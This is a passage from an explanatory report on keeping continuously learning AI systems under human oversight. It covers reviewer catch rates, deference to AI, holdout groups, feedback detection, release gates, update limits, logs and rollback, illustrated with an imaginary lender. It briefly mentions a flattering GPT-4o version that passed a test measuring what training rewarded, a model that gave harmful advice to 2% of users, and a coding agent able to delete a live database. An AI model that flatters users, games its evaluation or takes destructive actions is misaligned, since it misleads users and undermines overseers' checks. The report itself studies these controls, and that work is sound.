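The 1% limit assumes that the officer notices every mistake. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If the credit officer catches 30% of mistakes and finds none in 300 files, the limit rises to 3.3%.

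Reviewers may also defer to the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so a real product could have a smaller effect in a clinic.

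*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found much less deference in an experiment where people identified something themselves, saw advice from an AI and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the US Military Academy 3.9% of the time. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap, but committing to an answer first may well have helped. An operator can copy this with little extra work by hiding the system's decision until the reviewer has decided.

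Letting reviewers override the system can make decisions worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. Combinations did better where the people were more accurate than the AI, so overrides may do more harm as models improve. Having reviewers rule on a sample of cases avoids this problem if the operator uses the rulings to measure the error rate and looks into disagreements before changing anything.

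Good tools can make reviewers faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people check the paperwork in debt cases and cites the documents behind its findings. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and reviewing time fell by over 25%. Citations let reviewers check the evidence instead of trusting the assistant's conclusion, which the radiologists couldn't do because they were given only a suggestion.

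How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer financial drafts, each with nine figures to check. Each check took three minutes, and each missed error meant losing ten hours. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so it saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The reviewer caught 32% of the faulty drafts with one check, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment doesn't show how people behave, but the break-even calculation applies to them too. If a lender does this calculation from its own accounts, it will leave out most of the cost of a wrong refusal, which falls on the applicant.

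An operator can't use a system's accuracy to predict how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing. The lender could do this by planting 40 known mistakes among the officer's files. If she finds 12, the lender can estimate that she catches 30% of mistakes and correct the limit for those she misses.

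### Random decisions and a group outside the loop

The imaginary lender could learn whether refused applicants would repay by approving a small share of them at random. The credit officer can't tell this from their files. If 60% of them would repay, each loan costs the lender $150 on average, so it would spend $30,000 on 200 loans to estimate the repayment rate to within about seven percentage points. Defaulting also harms borrowers, and 66% of the loans that Monedo granted at random in Spain went bad.

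Randomness is easier to justify when both actions are acceptable. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how Oralytics deliberately kept its policy random and held the probability of each action within a preset range.

Random approvals don't show whether the lender's scores are pushing people into default. To find out, the lender can keep a randomly chosen group of borrowers outside the loop and charge them the standard rate whatever their score. In the earlier example, about 20% of such a group would have defaulted, half the rate among scored borrowers. Lyft's switchback test made a similar comparison between time periods.

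*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes using such a held-out group to retrain models as well as to check them. Its example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases, so a model retrained on these women would underestimate the risk. Doctors would treat women in the held-out group without a score, and those women's outcomes would be used to train the next model. Using women who had a score but no aspirin wouldn't be enough, because their doctors had mostly seen that their risk was low.

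If the group is too small, the next model is inaccurate for everyone, and if it is too large, too many women go without a score. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the researchers estimated the best size at 10,271, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases. Based on the rates they give, roughly 17 to 32 more women in the group of 10,271 would develop pre-eclampsia than if they had received scores. The estimate relies partly on synthetic data, so it illustrates the trade-off rather than recommending a size for any hospital.

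Leaving those women without a score is hard to defend to them individually. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that the alternatives, never updating the score or retraining it on affected records, give inaccurate scores to the whole population. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a held-out group leads to lower total costs in the long run than either alternative. The proof doesn't address whether the women should be asked for consent, or what happens to the estimate if many decline.

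### Finding feedback with noise

A held-out group is hard to arrange when several models feed into one another and nobody knows all the routes by which a prediction can come back. In 2014, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, proposed a test that works without knowing the routes. The system calculates a prediction *y*ₜ, adds a small random number *ν*ₜ and publishes the sum. If the feedback is linear, the next prediction is

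*y*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ₊₁ + *β*(*y*ₜ + *ν*ₜ)

Here *u*ₜ₊₁ is what the system would have predicted if it had never published anything, and *β* is the strength of the feedback. Regressing tomorrow's predictions on the noise gives an estimate of *β*, because the noise comes from a random number generator and only feedback can link it to those predictions. Comparing today's predictions with tomorrow's won't reveal *β*, because a risky borrower tends to stay risky even without feedback.

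Suppose a lender rescores its borrowers every month. It raises a randomly chosen half of the scores by 2 points and lowers the rest by 2. If the next month's scores, before any new noise is added, average 2 points higher in the raised half than in the lowered half, a 4-point gap has caused a 2-point gap, so *β* is 0.5. The standard error is roughly the natural spread of the new scores, divided by the spread of the noise and by the square root of the number of borrowers. With a natural spread of 10 points and 10,000 borrowers, it is 10/(2 × 100) = 0.05. Feedback of 0.5 would be easy to detect, but feedback of 0.05 would be barely detectable even with about 40,000 borrowers. Using less noise would disturb borrowers less, but the test would need more of them.

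Wager and colleagues also handle nonlinear feedback. They tested the method on about 100,000 data points from a search engine, using half to fit the model. They added the feedback themselves, using about half a dozen rules, and the method recovered its general shape. Because they simulated the feedback on historical data, the test doesn't show how much feedback the search engine really had.

The noise makes some borrowers pay slightly more interest by chance and changes the decision for a few near a cutoff. The method can also miss feedback that affects everyone at once. In the earlier example, retraining raised all borrowers' scores together, so one person's noise would hardly have affected her own next score. The lender could still detect the problem by regressing defaults on the noise, but with noise of 2 points it would need about 50,000 borrowers for a standard error of 0.1.

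### Gates the learner hasn't trained for

A release gate is of little use if it measures what training has just rewarded, as OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o did. It needs at least one measure that training doesn't use. For a coding agent, that measure could be project maintainers' judgments of a sample of its fixes, and for a lender, the share of borrowers who fall behind on their other bills.

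Whether an update passes a gate also depends on which version it is compared with. If a gate compares each version with the one before and lets accuracy fall by half a percentage point, accuracy can fall ten points over 20 releases without any release failing. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, scores every update against the version in use at the start and counts the cases that got worse. An update that fixes 30 of 1,000 test cases and breaks 20 others raises the average, but the 20 may include the cases that matter most.

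Tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If an update with no real benefit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tests 430 such updates in three months will release about 20 of them. In its guidance on change plans, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep test data away from developers, prevent bias if they use the same data repeatedly, compare each update with the original version, and check high-risk groups of patients. The agency had little experience of continuous learning when it finalised the guidance in December 2024. According to Healthcare Dive, the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't change.

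Gates miss problems that nobody thought to test for, and they delay good updates along with bad ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends strict gates for tools that can do serious damage and looser ones for assistants that can only read. It also suggests giving a new version to a small share of users first and withdrawing it automatically if it crosses set limits.

### Limits on each update

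A limit on the size of an update catches sudden failures. The lender could run every new model on 10,000 past applications and hold it back for inspection if more than 2% of the decisions change. If the payment system malfunctioned one night and recorded every instalment as missed, this check would stop the resulting model from reaching applicants. Counting changed decisions is better than measuring changes in the weights, because a small change in the weights can move many people across a cutoff.

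The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests measuring the distance from the version that evaluators tested, which also catches slow drift. But a 2% limit might still let through a model like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which gave harmful advice to 2% of its users. The limit also doesn't catch a model that is wrong because it hasn't changed. In a real recession, when the lender needs a large change quickly, the inspection delays that change and costs the lender money.

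Operators can also limit which data goes into an update. Oralytics stored malformed data but didn't use it in updates, according to *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024).

### A log that can rebuild the record

In an *append-only log*, people can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. Suppose the imaginary lender discovers that it credited four borrowers' payments to the wrong accounts and recorded them as defaults. A clerk adds four corrections and the original entries stay in place, so the lender can recompute both the 79% the system used and the 83% it should have used. It can also list everyone it refused in the meantime because of the error. In an ordinary table, the clerk would overwrite the four entries, and nobody could tell later what the system had relied on.

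The log is the best check for tracing a change and finding the people it affected. It has to record the inputs, version and outcome of every decision, and the probability of each action if the policy is random. Rebuilding a trained model also requires the code and the order of the training data, and even then the weights may not match exactly. The log can't show what would have happened if the system had made a different decision.

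Such a log can rebuild the record only if it holds more than the legal minimum. At 5 kilobytes an entry, Tab's 400 million daily requests would fill 2 terabytes a day. Permanent entries also conflict with people's requests to erase their data, so the operator needs a way to remove personal details and keep the rest. Removing those details makes exact replay harder.

Somebody also has to monitor the log. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that failures in a learning system can otherwise spread "rapidly and silently". Trella and colleagues sorted possible problems by severity in advance, and software emailed the developers about the serious ones. Their systems caught database timeouts and programs that had run out of memory. These are engineering faults, and the trials provide no evidence that the same alarms would catch a system that runs without such faults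 but learns the wrong thing.

### Rolling back

Restoring an earlier version is the quickest way to stop a harmful change, and OpenAI needed about a day to do it with GPT-4o. The operator has to keep the old version working and decide beforehand what should trigger its return. In the two trials, when the algorithm failed, the system chose at random, with equal probability, whether to send a message. That was acceptable for toothbrushing, but a lender can't decide loans at random, so it would need to fall back on its last approved model.

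Stored notes are easier to undo than changes to a model's weights. *RADE* (2026) points out that an operator can correct or delete a stored item without retraining the model. But if an operator restores only the old weights, the model will learn the same mistake from the faulty records at the next update. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends keeping memory and weight rollbacks separately auditable, and recording which memory entry or model update came before each harmful decision.

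Neither kind reverses past refusals, so the lender still has to use the log to find the people affected. A rollback also discards every good update made since the restored version. Behdin and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the old version may no longer suit current conditions.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Stakes are low when the user can see a mistake and easily undo it, as with a code suggestion, and high when the person affected can't see it or can't reverse it. A coding agent that can delete a live database is therefore high-stakes, as automated lending is.

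| Check | Code suggestions | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled rulings | A few hundred a quarter, to see whether the reward still matches good work | Every month, with extra cases from small groups and planted mistakes |
| Random decisions | The exploration already in the policy | A small share of refused applicants, with a cap on total losses |
| Group outside the loop | About 1% of users on a fixed version | Some borrowers at the standard rate, whatever their score |
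| Noise | Optional | Before connecting the score to other models |
| Release gate | Automatic, with one measure that training doesn't use | The same, plus results by group and a named person who approves the version |
| Update limit | Automatic pause | Pause until someone has explained the change |
| Log | A sample of requests, for a few weeks | Every decision, until the loan has ended and the time for complaints has passed |
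| Rollback | Automatic | Automatic, followed by a search for people the bad version refused |

The numbers in the table are judgements, and an operator with better information about its own errors should change them. A low-stakes loop can run almost entirely on automatic checks, with people reviewing mainly the reward. The checks in the high-stakes column cost much more in staff and bad loans, but they slow a lender less than they would slow Cursor. A lender waits a year to learn the outcome of a one-year loan, so spending a month checking each new model delays its learning only slightly.
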